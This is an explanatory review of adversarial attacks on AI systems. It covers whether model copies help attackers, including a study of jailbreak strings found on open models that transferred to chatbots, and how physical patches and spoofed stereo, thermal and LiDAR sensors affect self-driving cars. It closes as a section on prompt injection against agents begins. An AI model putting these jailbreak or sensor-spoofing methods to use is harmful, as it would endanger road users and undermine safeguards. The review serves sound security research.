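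Anthropic warns that models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the protections that stop Claude from helping with weapons or cyberattacks. A copy without them is more dangerous but less useful for finding ways around Claude's protections. If the copy never refuses a request, an attacker cannot use it to learn what would make Claude stop refusing.

A copy of KataGo trained on records of its ordinary games would learn very little about KataGo's weakness in handling closed rings of stones, because few appear in those games. The copy might still make the same mistake, as other Go programs do. In that case, the attacker could have found the weakness by studying any similar program, without making a copy.

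A close copy of the target matters more when an attacker needs to predict its exact responses. The adversary trained against KataGo usually lost to Leela Zero, another Go program, and a faithful copy of Leela Zero would probably have helped the adversary predict that program's moves.

### When copies have helped attackers

The clearest evidence that copying a system can help an attacker comes from image classifiers. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2017) sent 6,400 queries to a digit classifier hosted by the company MetaMind and trained a substitute on the answers. They designed altered digits to fool the substitute, and 84% of these also fooled the original.

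That does not establish how much the queries added, because altered digits often transfer between unrelated classifiers. In RAND's experiment on an image classifier, an attacker with full knowledge of the target lowered its accuracy by only ten percentage points more than an attacker whose surrogate had never copied the target. Even with a perfect copy, the second attacker could therefore have lowered accuracy by at most ten more points, although the gap may be larger for systems that are harder to imitate.

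In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used openly published models to find strings of text that make chatbots comply with requests they should refuse. One of those models, Vicuna, had been trained on conversations with ChatGPT. The strings worked much better on OpenAI's models than on Claude 2, where they succeeded 2.1% of the time, and the researchers suggested that Vicuna's training data might be the reason.

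If so, even a rough copy can share some of the original's weaknesses, including weaknesses in its refusals. But the strings also worked on Google's PaLM 2 about two-thirds of the time, even though Vicuna was not a copy of that model. Claude 2 may simply have been harder to attack.

### Copies of control policies

Direct evidence about policies that control something step by step is sparse and comes from small simulations. Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, trained copies of policies by imitation and used them to develop attacks on the originals. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, first used a policy's actions to guess what kind of algorithm had trained it, then trained a copy with the same kind of algorithm. They report that the copy significantly raised the success rate of adversarial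 attacks on the original.

So extraction can help attackers against control policies, at least when they have good data. The tasks were simple, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart and playing the video game Pong. The attackers also had recordings of both the policy's observations and its actions. Someone filming a delivery robot would not have its sensor data and would have far fewer recordings of unusual situations.

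An attacker developing an adversarial policy would use a copy of the target system mainly to train against. The 20 million time steps of training that Gleave and colleagues used are easy to run in a simulator. Against a real robot that makes ten decisions a second, the same training would take about 23 days without a break, and the robot's owner would probably notice. An attacker with a good copy could do nearly all of that training in private.

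Training an attack against a copy favours whatever makes the copy fail, and some of those failures will come from mistakes the original doesn't make. A long search may well find these first, because an imperfect copy is likely to behave oddly in the strange situations an adversary creates. The resulting policy might always beat the copy and never beat the original. This could happen even if the copy closely matches recordings of the original's normal behaviour, so the attacker would have to test the attack on the real system.

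To measure how much extraction helps an attacker, researchers would need to compare attacks developed on a copy of the target with attacks developed on an unrelated model for the same task, and with attacks developed by querying the target directly the same number of times. This comparison matters especially for cars, because the researchers who tested altered signs on commercial vehicles developed their attacks on public models, not on copies of the vehicles' software.

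## Whether altered objects and signals fool real sensors

A change that fools a model must still fool it when captured by a sensor. The attacker can alter an object, or the light and heat around it, but does not control how the sensor turns the scene into numbers.

### Why a digital change fails on a real object

In the earlier example of a linear classifier with 10,000 inputs, tiny changes move the score by 1.0 because each one matches the sign of its weight. If the camera records the altered picture one pixel too far to the left, each change is multiplied by the weight of a neighbouring pixel instead. If neighbouring weights have unrelated signs, most of the changes then cancel and the score moves by only about 0.01. Networks built for images tolerate small shifts better than this, so attacks on them do too, but rotating, shrinking or blurring the picture can disrupt this match in a similar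 way.

A camera records less of an alteration's detail from farther away. A sign that covers 100 by 100 pixels at 10 metres covers 50 by 50 at 20 metres, so each pixel averages an area that four pixels recorded before. If the alteration brightened two of those four and darkened the other two equally, the changes cancel out. A slanted view squashes the pattern, changing light alters its colours, and a printer cannot reproduce every shade. The camera's software then adjusts the contrast and compresses the image.

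Printing and photographing an altered picture can be enough to defeat an attack. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), researchers printed altered pictures, photographed them with an ordinary phone and gave the photographs to an image classifier. The classifier read the pictures correctly when the researchers had calculated the changes on the digital image alone. When they also accounted for the distortions of printing and photographing, its accuracy fell to zero in many cases. Those changes worked poorly when the researchers gave the classifier the digital files directly.

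### One change for many conditions

The general method is to look for a single change that works on average over many conditions. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), Athalye and colleagues called it Expectation Over Transformation. The attacker looks for the change d that solves:

maximise E[L(f(t(x + d)), y)], subject to a limit on d

As before, x is the original input, y its correct label, f the model and L the loss. The symbol t stands for a transformation, such as turning the object by ten degrees or halving its size in the picture. The expression t(x + d) is the altered object as a camera might record it under one set of conditions. E is the average over all the transformations the attacker includes.

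Suppose there are only three conditions, and the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. A loss of 0.1 means the model is about 90% sure of the right answer, 3.0 means 5%, and 6.9 means 0.1%. With invented figures for three possible changes:

| Change | Loss from the front | Loss from the side | Loss from far away | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.4 |
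| B | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| C | 6.9 | 6.9 | 0.1 | 4.6 |

An attacker who works from one photograph gets change A. Change B has a higher average across viewing conditions, although it is weaker from the front. Change C has the highest average, but the model still reads the object correctly from far away. This failure at a distance may not matter to an attacker who needs only one mistake, but it matters a lot to one trying to hide a sign from a car that remembers any sign it has detected once. The average also covers only the conditions the attacker thought to include, which may not resemble a wet road at night.

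### What the early experiments established

Kurakin and colleagues ran the first well-known physical test in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016). They altered pictures using full access to Inception v3, a network that names the main object in a picture. They then printed the pictures, photographed the prints with a phone and gave the photographs to the network, which misclassified a significant fraction of them.

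Two reviews describe the conditions of that test differently. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) stresses that the researchers did not fix the camera angle or the lighting. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the printed pictures seem to work only when they are right in front of the camera and conditions vary little. Both can be true, because the angle could drift a little without covering a wide range. In the 2024 experiment, which followed the same procedure with a newer phone, purely digital changes did not survive, so the result probably also depends on the printer and camera.

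In 2017, Lu and colleagues argued that a moving car records a sign from too many distances and angles for one alteration to work. Athalye's team answered part of that objection with 3D-printed objects whose surfaces they had altered using the averaging method. The best known, a turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle from most angles, showed that a single physical object can fool a classifier over a wide range of views, a possibility Lu's team had left open. However, the turtle was not tested from a moving car, and the classifier was a research model.

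Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on stop signs and recorded them from a moving car. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, reports that their method often fooled road-sign classifiers in these drive-by tests. The results disproved skeptics' original claim that no alteration could survive a changing view. It remained reasonable to doubt that the stickers would fool a complete car, which must first find the sign in the whole scene.

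### Stereo cameras

Much of the recent work exploits the way a sensor measures the world instead of the network that interprets the measurements. A stereo camera, for example, has two lenses side by side and calculates distance by finding the same point in both pictures. *DoubleStar* (2021), an earlier attack that used light against a commercial stereo camera, sets out the standard formula:

z = F × b / s

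Here z is the distance to the point, F is the focal length in pixels, b is the gap between the lenses, and s is how far the point shifts between the two pictures. If F is 800 pixels and b is 0.1 metres, a car 10 metres away shifts by 8 pixels. If the software matches the wrong points and measures 12 pixels, it puts the car at 6.7 metres, which is 3.3 metres too close. An equal error in the other direction, to 4 pixels, puts the car at 20 metres, which is 10 metres too far.

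Stereo cameras are likely to match the wrong points on a repeating surface such as a fence, because one post looks like the next. In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) showed that an attacker can use this ambiguity to control the distance a camera reports, without adversarial machine learning. They tested two popular commercial cameras, the ZED2 and the Intel RealSense D435. With the ZED2, they could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer than it was. Two conventional matching algorithms, three neural networks and a model that combines stereo pictures with LiDAR had similar weaknesses.

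In a driving test with real sensors, half a second of exposure was enough to trigger emergency braking in a popular autonomous driving framework. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that the team used a real vehicle at the university's controlled test facility, not in traffic. The researchers tested speeds of up to 40 km/h only in CARLA, a driving simulator.

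Lu proposes that cars take a majority vote over recent frames. At 30 frames per second, the half second covers 15 frames, so a short vote would not have prevented the braking. A much longer vote might have, but it would also delay braking for a real obstacle. The car braked because part of a vehicle seemed too near. An obstacle that seems 20 metres too far away could be more dangerous, but the measurement alone does not show that a car would hit it.

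Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, points out that the same errors can happen naturally. This makes the result harder to dismiss as a laboratory trick and gives developers a reason to fix the problem even if they don't expect attacks.

Xing, Cao and colleagues found in *DepthVanish* (2025) that repeated textures which mislead stereo software in digital images work poorly as physical patches. This is compatible with the success of Bhupathiraju's team, because earlier researchers had optimised those textures digitally, whereas that team exploited the matching process itself and tested the effect on real cameras.

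A clean view from one lens evidently does not correct a distorted view from the other, although some researchers had hoped that a second lens would defeat attacks designed for a single camera. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) tested a commercial RealSense camera with a scratched cover over one lens and the other lens left clean. In a motionless scene, part of the picture turned into a false surface much closer to the camera. The attacker has to reach the camera, which limits the threat. *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* (2025), a test on a large set of recorded images, found that ordinary visual illusions fool leading depth models whether they use one view, two or several.

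### Cameras that merge several exposures

Many cameras handle scenes with both very bright and very dark areas by taking several exposures in quick succession and merging them. Short exposures keep detail in the bright areas, and long ones keep it in the shadows. This technique, one form of high dynamic range (HDR) imaging, relies on the light staying steady between exposures. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, disrupted it with pulsed light, which reaches some exposures more than others. The merged picture can then be darker than it would be with the light off.

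The first tests were indoors on seven cameras, most of them consumer products. They compared the attack with steady light and randomly flashing light to separate its effect from ordinary dazzle. Under the attack, half the frames from an iPhone 16 Pro lost at least 80% of their brightness compared with steady light, as did about a third of those from a Wyze security camera. The Wyze camera reacted as if the scene had gone dark in all ten trials of the attack and in none of the trials with the other lights.

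Some of the other cameras produced brighter pictures, and one lost contrast only in places. A camera that was not merging exposures also darkened severely in more than a quarter of its frames, although it rarely reached the 80% threshold. So strong flashing light probably explains some of the damage, and merging only part of it.

The team then tested a comma 3X, a commercial device that owners add to their cars to run openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program. The car was parked outdoors with the light directly in front of it. The area around a traffic cone darkened severely in 23 of 100 frames. A speed-limit sign and a pedestrian became brighter instead, with glare around them. The openpilot screen normally showed a green path when the road was clear and a red one when something blocked it, but during the attack it showed neither.

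Domeke and colleagues state that they did not demonstrate a failure of object detection, planning or control, so their results do not establish that the car would have done anything dangerous. In their simulations, the effect was strong only at night and fell off sharply beyond about 10 metres. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers that distance in about 0.7 seconds, so a fixed light by the road would have very little time to work.

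### Thermal cameras

Thermal cameras record heat, so they can pick out people at night and in fog, but they have to represent a wide range of temperatures with a limited number of shades. A camera might spread the temperatures in a scene evenly over 256 shades of grey. If the scene runs from 10 to 40°C, a pedestrian 10 degrees warmer than the background stands out by about 85 shades. If something at 110°C comes into view, the same pedestrian stands out by only about 26.

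A hot object at the roadside can make a pedestrian fade from a thermal camera's image. Cameras normally prevent this by using an uneven scale to convert heat to brightness, but Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *The Heat is On* that the scale can become nearly even in common driving scenes. They tested three commercial thermal cameras, each with three detectors they had adapted to thermal images. On recorded driving images, the attack cut a standard score for detecting pedestrians by up to 50%.

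The outdoor results were worse for the defender. With the cameras on a car driven at 40 km/h, all three detectors missed the pedestrian every time in images from the FLIR Boson. With the InfiRay T2S, they missed the pedestrian 93% to 100% of the time, depending on the detector. Miss rates were lower with the third camera, the XK-C130, at between 43% and 78%. The researchers suspect its manufacturer uses a different scaling method.

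The set-up may explain part of the FLIR result. In at least the night-time test with a crossing pedestrian, the researchers adjusted the FLIR camera to imitate a scene with widely varying temperatures, which the attack requires. They report this adjustment only for the FLIR, but the InfiRay did about as badly.

Another attack used the camera's regular recalibration to leave a human shape in the image for minutes after a heat source had gone. At 40 km/h, the detectors classified it as a pedestrian at least 92% of the time with the InfiRay camera and at least 55% with the FLIR. The attacker must first hold the heat source within a few metres of the victim's camera, so the attack works best on a stopped car.

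Adding an ordinary camera helped only sometimes. The researchers added the thermal effects to recorded thermal images and left the matching colour images untouched. One model that combined the two lost 0.80 on a pedestrian score that had been at least 0.94 out of 1, while another lost 0.31. Both models had the same evidence from the colour images but weighted it differently.

Earlier thermal attacks relied on clothing with hot or cold patches. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) notes that many of them fit only one pose, size or frame, a limitation much like the one Lu's team found in altered signs. A survey, *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026), compares physical patches with attacks on the camera's image processing. The patches require less knowledge of the camera but more control over the scene.

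### LiDAR

A LiDAR unit fires laser pulses and times their echoes. The distance to an object is c × t / 2, where c is the speed of light and t is the delay. An echo after 200 billionths of a second means the object is 30 metres away. If an attacker's pulse reaches the receiver after 100 billionths of a second, the unit records a point at 15 metres instead. An attacker can try to use such pulses to create a false object, or to hide a real one by drowning out its echoes.

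For years, researchers tested LiDAR spoofing attacks almost entirely on one older unit, the Velodyne VLP-16. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) tested nine popular commercial units. On the VLP-16, they injected over 6,000 false points in shapes of their choosing, such as a car or a person, compared with about 200 points in earlier attacks. Choosing the shape was not feasible on the other eight units.

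Newer LiDAR units vary the timing of their pulses or give them a fingerprint so that the receiver can recognise them. These features exist mainly to stop nearby LiDARs from interfering with each other, but they also block attacks that depend on predicting the next pulse. A cruder attack, which floods the receiver with pulses, needs no prediction and could still remove objects from newer units' data. The tests were stationary, at distances of up to 10 metres.

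In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, a largely overlapping team, attacked a newer commercial LiDAR unit on a car driven at up to 60 km/h on a private test road. They hid a pedestrian standing beside the lane from the manufacturer's own detector at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, roughly the braking distance at that speed. Without the attack, the detector found the pedestrian every time between 20 and 40 metres. At 60 km/h, a car takes about three seconds to go from 70 metres away to 20, so the attack worked for much longer than a single frame.

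Fingerprinting weakened the flooding attack, which removed at most about 20% of the points from two units that use it. A more elaborate version, which required knowledge of how the unit scans, removed at least 96% indoors. On the road at 60 km/h, this version hid the pedestrian every time beyond 40 metres but only 50% of the time between 20 and 30 metres. The 50% figure may overstate the attack's effect, because the detector found the pedestrian only 49% of the time at that range without an attack. If the researchers counted every missed pedestrian as a success, the attack had no measurable effect there.

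They also attacked a vehicle while it was driving itself on a private road at night. It used an older commercial LiDAR and Autoware, an open-source driving program. Without the attack, it stopped 7 metres before an inflatable mock car. Under attack at 5 km/h, it hit the mock car. In another test at 15 km/h, it stopped for a wall that did not exist and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted. They kept the speeds low for safety and because the road was short. Autoware detected objects in this test with a conventional algorithm that grouped nearby points, so the crash did not require fooling a neural network.

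Attackers can also disrupt lidar without lasers. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) describes electromagnetic interference that affected five commercial lidar units and could hide an object from 5 metres away. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) used false laser points to make a vehicle misjudge its position, but notes that the attack may be less effective against newer units with anti-interference features.

Those features offer only partial protection. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026), which proposes a more resistant chip, notes that adaptive attacks still work against timing-based fingerprints. Software has trouble repairing the damage afterwards. According to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026), flooding leaves nearly random points, with too little structure to recover the scene from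 them alone.

### From staged tests to traffic

| Sensor, all commercial | Test closest to real driving | Software that received the data |
|---|---|---|
| Stereo camera | Real vehicle at a controlled facility | A driving framework, which braked |
| Camera that merges exposures | Parked car outdoors | openpilot, whose displayed path disappeared |
| Thermal camera | Staged drive at 40 km/h | Research detectors that did not control the car |
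| Newer LiDAR | Private road at 60 km/h | Detectors that did not control the car |
| Older LiDAR | Private road at 5 and 15 km/h | Autoware, which drove the vehicle |

None of these attacks took place in traffic, where researchers could hardly have run them safely. A more important limitation, shown in the last column, is that none of the tests used a carmaker's own driver-assistance software, unlike the tests of altered signs on commercial cars. The sensors, however, were commercially available. In the fastest tests, a person also drove the car. We therefore have strong evidence that outsiders can corrupt the output of commercial sensors, but much weaker evidence about how a production car would respond.

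The studies are also not fully independent. Kentaro Yoshioka of Keio University worked on the stereo study and both of Sato's LiDAR studies, and Qi Alfred Chen of the University of California, Irvine, worked on the thermal study and the same two LiDAR studies. This overlap is no reason to doubt the measurements, but replication by an unconnected group would make them more convincing, especially for the attacks at speed.

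An attacker who targets the sensor can avoid much of the difficulty of copying a driving policy. To fool a car's LiDAR, for example, they can buy the same unit, take it apart and practise on it in private. This gives them close to the access the Go researchers had to KataGo, although they still have to aim at a moving car.

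## Whether a perception error becomes a dangerous action

A car can miss a sign or misjudge a distance and still drive safely, because the error has to pass through tracking, planning and control before it affects the steering or brakes. Each of these stages can absorb an error, and some can also make it worse. Few researchers have traced an attack through all of them. When Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues looked for studies of attacks on whole vehicles, they started with 9,748 search results and kept 21 papers.

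### Why the timing of an error matters

A detector's average error rate is a poor guide to how a car will drive, because errors matter much more at some distances than at others. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested openpilot's perception model on recorded videos, altering the part that showed the car ahead. The strongest attack made the model misjudge the distance by an average of 34 metres when the other car was within 20 metres, and by about 8 metres when it was farther away. Random noise caused an average error of 0.3 metres at most. The errors were largest where a driver would have the least time to correct them, but a test on recorded video cannot show whether the car would have crashed.

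An attack on a stop sign matters most while the car still has room to brake. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) printed stop signs altered by three published methods, filmed them from 45 to 4 metres away, and measured how often four detectors found them at each distance. They then drove a simulated car towards a stop sign at 25 to 35 mph, randomly deleting detections of the sign to match the measured rates. The attacks hid the sign in about 45% of frames on average, but the car never ran it.

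The attacks mostly failed to hide the stop sign at the distances where the simulated car needed to detect it. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to stop. One attack hid the sign in 53% of frames overall, but between 15 and 20 metres the detector still found it in 90% of frames, so the car detected the sign in time to stop. When the researchers redesigned the attacks to target the distances that mattered for braking, the car ran the sign in about 70% of runs, even though the share of frames in which the attacks worked rose by only about a third.

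The reassuring first result also did not hold for pedestrians. A patterned T-shirt from earlier research, used unchanged, led to collisions in about 47% of simulated runs.

### Tracking from frame to frame

A tracker links detections in successive frames into a record of each object's position and speed. Many trackers add an object only after several detections in a row and drop it only after several misses in a row. Suppose an attack has a 90% chance of hiding a sign in each frame, independently of the other frames. The chance that any given 6 consecutive frames are all misses is 0.9^6, or 53%, so a tracker that drops objects after 6 misses could easily lose the sign. For a tracker that waits for 40 misses, or two seconds at 20 frames per second, the chance for any given 40 consecutive frames is 0.9^40, or about 1.5%.

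An attack on a detector may need to be almost perfect to affect tracking. In *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) found that attacks aimed only at detection had to succeed over 98% of the time, which no method at the time could do.

A tracker predicts where each object will be next, so a few false positions can lead it to assign an object a false speed. It then predicts the wrong position for the object and may keep doing so after the attack has stopped. Jia and colleagues exploited this weakness on recorded driving video. With three altered frames, their attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time, compared with at most 25% for attacks that targeted only the detector.

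### Four commercial cars

Wang and colleagues, the 2023 team plus one new member, later tested commercial vehicles in the study of altered signs described earlier. They borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024. Two could recognise stop signs and three could recognise 25 mph speed-limit signs, giving the team five functions to attack. They tried three published sign-hiding methods against each function, with each method developed on two public vision models, for a total of 30 combinations. They drove past every altered sign three times at 5 mph, on the roof of a parking structure in afternoon sun.

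Two of the 30 combinations worked all three times and the other 28 had no effect, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% on unfamiliar models. Both successes were against the stop-sign function of the same car, and every attack on that car's speed-limit function failed.

The transfer rates reported in the original papers were also poor predictors of which methods would work. One of the two successful methods transferred only 18.9% of the time in its own paper, while the method with the highest published rate, 89.8%, failed against every car.

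With only three attempts per combination, an attack that works half the time would still fail every attempt in one case out of eight. However, each of the 30 combinations gave the same result on all three attempts. If many of the attacks worked some of the time, a few should have produced mixed results, so most of the 28 failures are probably not due to chance.

The team estimates that its findings apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the US in 2023, which seems generous. The team named five candidates to conceal which cars it tested, and the estimate counts every sale by all five brands. It also assumes that one model represents everything its maker sells. If the untested brand is the largest of the five, the figure drops to about 19%.

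An attack counted as a success if the dashboard failed to show the sign when it should have. This is a better test than checking a detector frame by frame, because it covers everything the car does to recognise a sign. But a person was driving, and the researchers did not measure whether any car would have stopped or slowed by itself.

### How memory changes the odds

Wang and colleagues showed each of four cars a sign for one or three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove the car past the place where the sign had been. Three of the cars responded as if the sign were still there. Ordinary tracking usually drops an object within three seconds, but these cars stored a sign until they had passed its position.

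Suppose a car has m chances to detect a sign on its way past, and an attack works at each one with probability p. If the chances are independent, then:

probability that a real sign stays hidden = p^m

probability that a false sign appears at least once = 1 − (1 − p)^m

With 20 chances, as in the example near the start, a hiding attack that works with probability p = 0.9 each time has a 0.12 probability of working all 20 times. A false sign that appears with probability p = 0.1 each time has a 0.88 probability of appearing at least once.

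Independence is a simplification that strongly affects both probabilities. If an attack either works or fails for the whole approach, they return to 0.90 and 0.10. Real cases probably fall in between, because the camera's view changes gradually as the car gets closer.

Memory can reverse the ranking of published attacks. One earlier paper proposed ways to hide a stop sign and to fake one. Averaged over frames, the hiding attack worked 87.1% of the time against a known model, about three times as often as the faking attack. When Wang and colleagues recalculated the success rates to account for memory, the rate for hiding fell to 45.1% and the rate for faking rose to 87.6%.

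The researchers suggest that memory may be a major reason the attacks did so badly against commercial cars, but it can't be the only one. The one car without this memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function, while the car that failed to show altered stop signs has the memory. Some other difference, perhaps in the detection models, must explain why only the second car was vulnerable.

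The low test speed also helped the cars with a memory. If a car gets one chance per second to detect a sign, starting 50 metres away gives it about 22 chances at 5 mph but only about 4 at 30 mph. An attack with a 90% success rate at each chance would then hide the sign for the whole approach with probability 0.10 at 5 mph and 0.66 at 30 mph. The 6.67% figure may therefore understate how well the same attacks would work on a road.

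### Combining sensors

A second sensor can correct a false reading from the first if the software gives the second enough weight. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five programs that combine camera and radar data. The tests used recorded drives and disturbed one sensor at a time.

Strong motion blur in the camera images cut one program's object-detection score by 25%, while deleting 70% of the radar points cut it by less than 3%. Blur had a larger effect on programs that estimate distance. Even the weakest blur setting raised the average error of one of them from 2.0 to 7.2 metres.

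The radar attacks had little effect, mostly because these programs rely little on radar. Zhou and colleagues explain that the detection programs commonly use the camera to propose objects and then keep only the radar points that match a proposal. If the camera misses a car, such a program may discard the radar echo that would have revealed it.

The 25% figure may understate the problem, because the researchers blurred only the front camera, one of six on the cars that recorded the data. But the disturbances were simulated, and no vehicle acted on the results.

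An attacker can also try to fool several sensors at once. A printed pattern has no effect on radar, but an object's shape affects every sensor that detects it. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes 3D-printed objects that deceived a camera and LiDAR together and a later study that used a single object against camera, LiDAR and radar.

### Braking, steering and the driver

Emergency braking can prevent a crash when the main driving software is wrong, unless the braking system relies on the same faulty data. Chen, Xiao and colleagues tested this with openpilot in a driving simulator (*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, 2025). They inserted errors directly into the perception model's output, using error sizes reported in earlier attack studies. Their results therefore describe what happens after an error and do not measure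 how easily an attacker can cause one.

In one scenario, a car travelling at 50 mph approaches another travelling at 30 mph, so the gap closes at about 8.9 metres per second. When the gap is 20 metres, a collision is 2.2 seconds away, and the emergency system should brake with full force. If the perception model overestimates the gap by 38 metres, the error the researchers inserted at that range, the system calculates that a collision is 6.5 seconds away (58 / 8.9). At this speed, it starts braking only when that time is below 5.9 seconds, so it does not brake.

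With no safeguards, every simulated attack ended in an accident. The table gives the share of accidents that different safeguards prevented.

| Safeguards | Errors in distance | Errors in steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver who reacts in 2.5 seconds | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| Emergency braking that uses the faulty data | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| Emergency braking with its own sensor | 100% | 41% | 42% |
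| Driver, limits on commands, and emergency braking with its own sensor | 100% | 53% | 52% |

A separate sensor made emergency braking completely effective against distance errors. Steering errors were harder to correct because the car left its lane quickly. A driver who reacted in one second prevented 78% of the resulting accidents, while one who took 3.5 seconds prevented 40%.

When both kinds of error occurred together, a driver alone had a higher prevention rate than all the safeguards combined. Chen and colleagues attribute this to emergency braking, which overrides the driver, but the limits on commands, which block unusually strong acceleration or braking, seem to have contributed more. With a driver and these limits but no emergency braking, the prevention rate was only 38%, and adding emergency braking raised it to about 50%.

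Openpilot also crashed in 12 of 120 runs without any attack, mostly when the car ahead stopped suddenly, so the attacker did not cause all of these accidents. The simulated driver followed fixed rules, and a real driver might react later or not at all.

### When the car's reaction changes what it sees

In a closed-loop test, the vehicle's actions change what its sensors record next, whereas in an open-loop test, the software's decisions don't affect the vehicle. *AD²* (2026), a study of attacks on driving software, describes open-loop tests as insufficient. The feedback in a closed loop may correct an error. If a car drifts sideways, its camera records the lane markings shifting, and the software can steer it back. But feedback can also turn a small error into a crash. In the openpilot simulation, the attacked car came within about two metres of the vehicle ahead, where its camera could no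 longer detect that vehicle, and then accelerated into it.

A test can use a real car without being closed-loop. In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran path-prediction programs on an Audi Q8 as it drove through intersections. Their attack shifted the end of the predicted path by up to about 8 metres, but the predictions never reached the car's controls. The attack also relied on altering the scene data inside the software, which a roadside attacker could not do directly. A car that replans several times a second follows only the beginning of each predicted path, so an 8-metre error at the end would not necessarily make it swerve that far.

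In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) let an attack affect the steering of small robot cars driving at one to two metres per second. False lane lines from a projector caused large steering deviations. The cars had a single camera and no special defences, so little in the system could have corrected the error. Closed-loop evidence from full-size vehicles is scarce. The main examples are the emergency braking caused by false stereo distances and the low-speed tests of LiDAR attacks.

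### How far to trust a simulator

Most closed-loop evidence comes from simulators, which can overstate or understate the danger. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compares simulated and real runs, without attacks, of a small car that had to stay on a track and avoid obstacles. The car was driven either by a program with separate modules and LiDAR or by a single network that steered from camera images. The researchers also tested two mixed setups, one that gave the real car only simulated sensor data and one that added virtual objects to its real sensor data. The table lists the runs that ended in a collision or with the car off the track.

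| Test | Real car | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car, virtual objects added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate modules, hard course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Single network, hard course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Single network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |

The simulator missed real failures in two of these tests and showed failures in the third that did not happen on the real track. Perception caused the modular program's failures. When Lambertenghi and colleagues gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles, it completed every run, both in the simulator and on the real track. The sample is small and the car was a toy-sized model driving indoors, but the finding raises a concern for attack research, which depends on simulating perception accurately.

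The 2023 stop-sign study measured detection rates on real printed signs, but it deleted detections at random, frame by frame, which scatters the misses. Lu's team observed that real attacks tend to have consistent effects from one frame to the next. The misses therefore come in longer runs, and a tracker is more likely to drop the sign. The study's finding that the published attacks never made the car run a stop sign may be too optimistic.

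Other simulations may exaggerate the danger by giving the attacker too much control. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested attacks on planners that choose a path directly from sensor data. Digital changes tailored to each frame led to simulated collisions in 38.4% of cases, compared with 13.6% for a single patch that had to work in every frame, as a printed one would.

The behaviour of other traffic adds uncertainty. *DriveE2E* (2025), which presents a driving benchmark, notes that replayed recordings of real traffic are realistic but do not react to the car under test, while computer-controlled traffic reacts but may behave unrealistically. On a real road, another driver might brake in time to prevent a collision that a simulator records.

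### From driver assistance to robotaxis

The study of four commercial cars gives little basis for estimating how often the same attacks would work on a robotaxi. Wang and colleagues agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which car was which, so outsiders cannot link the vulnerable stop-sign function to a particular camera, supplier or software version, or find out whether any robotaxi uses something similar.

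The researchers looked at 13 car brands that offer sign reading. For 12 of them, including every brand they tested, they found no evidence that the function uses anything except a camera. Waymo's robotaxis also carry radar and LiDAR and use detailed maps. If the map includes a stop sign, the car can stop for it even when the camera doesn't detect it. The map doesn't help with a temporary sign that a road crew put up that morning.

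But a robotaxi has no driver to notice the mistake. In the openpilot simulation, a driver alone prevented 40% to 69% of accidents, depending on the type of error. A robotaxi has to make up for the missing driver with better sensors and software, so the success rate against robotaxis could be higher or lower than 6.67%.

The study shows that keeping software secret is not a complete defence, since attacks developed on public models worked every time against one closed commercial system. The reasoning about memory would also apply to any robotaxi that remembers the signs it detects. Attackers would then find it easier to make the car detect a false stop sign than to hide a real one, and the usual result would be an unnecessary stop. That is less dangerous than driving through a junction without stopping, though it could still cause a rear-end collision in fast traffic.

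## Whether planted text can redirect agents built on language models

The few altered signs that worked on a commercial car stopped its software from recognising a stop sign. An agent built on a language model can also read and act on words, whether on a sign or in an email, so an attacker can try to redirect it by writing instructions.

### One stream of text

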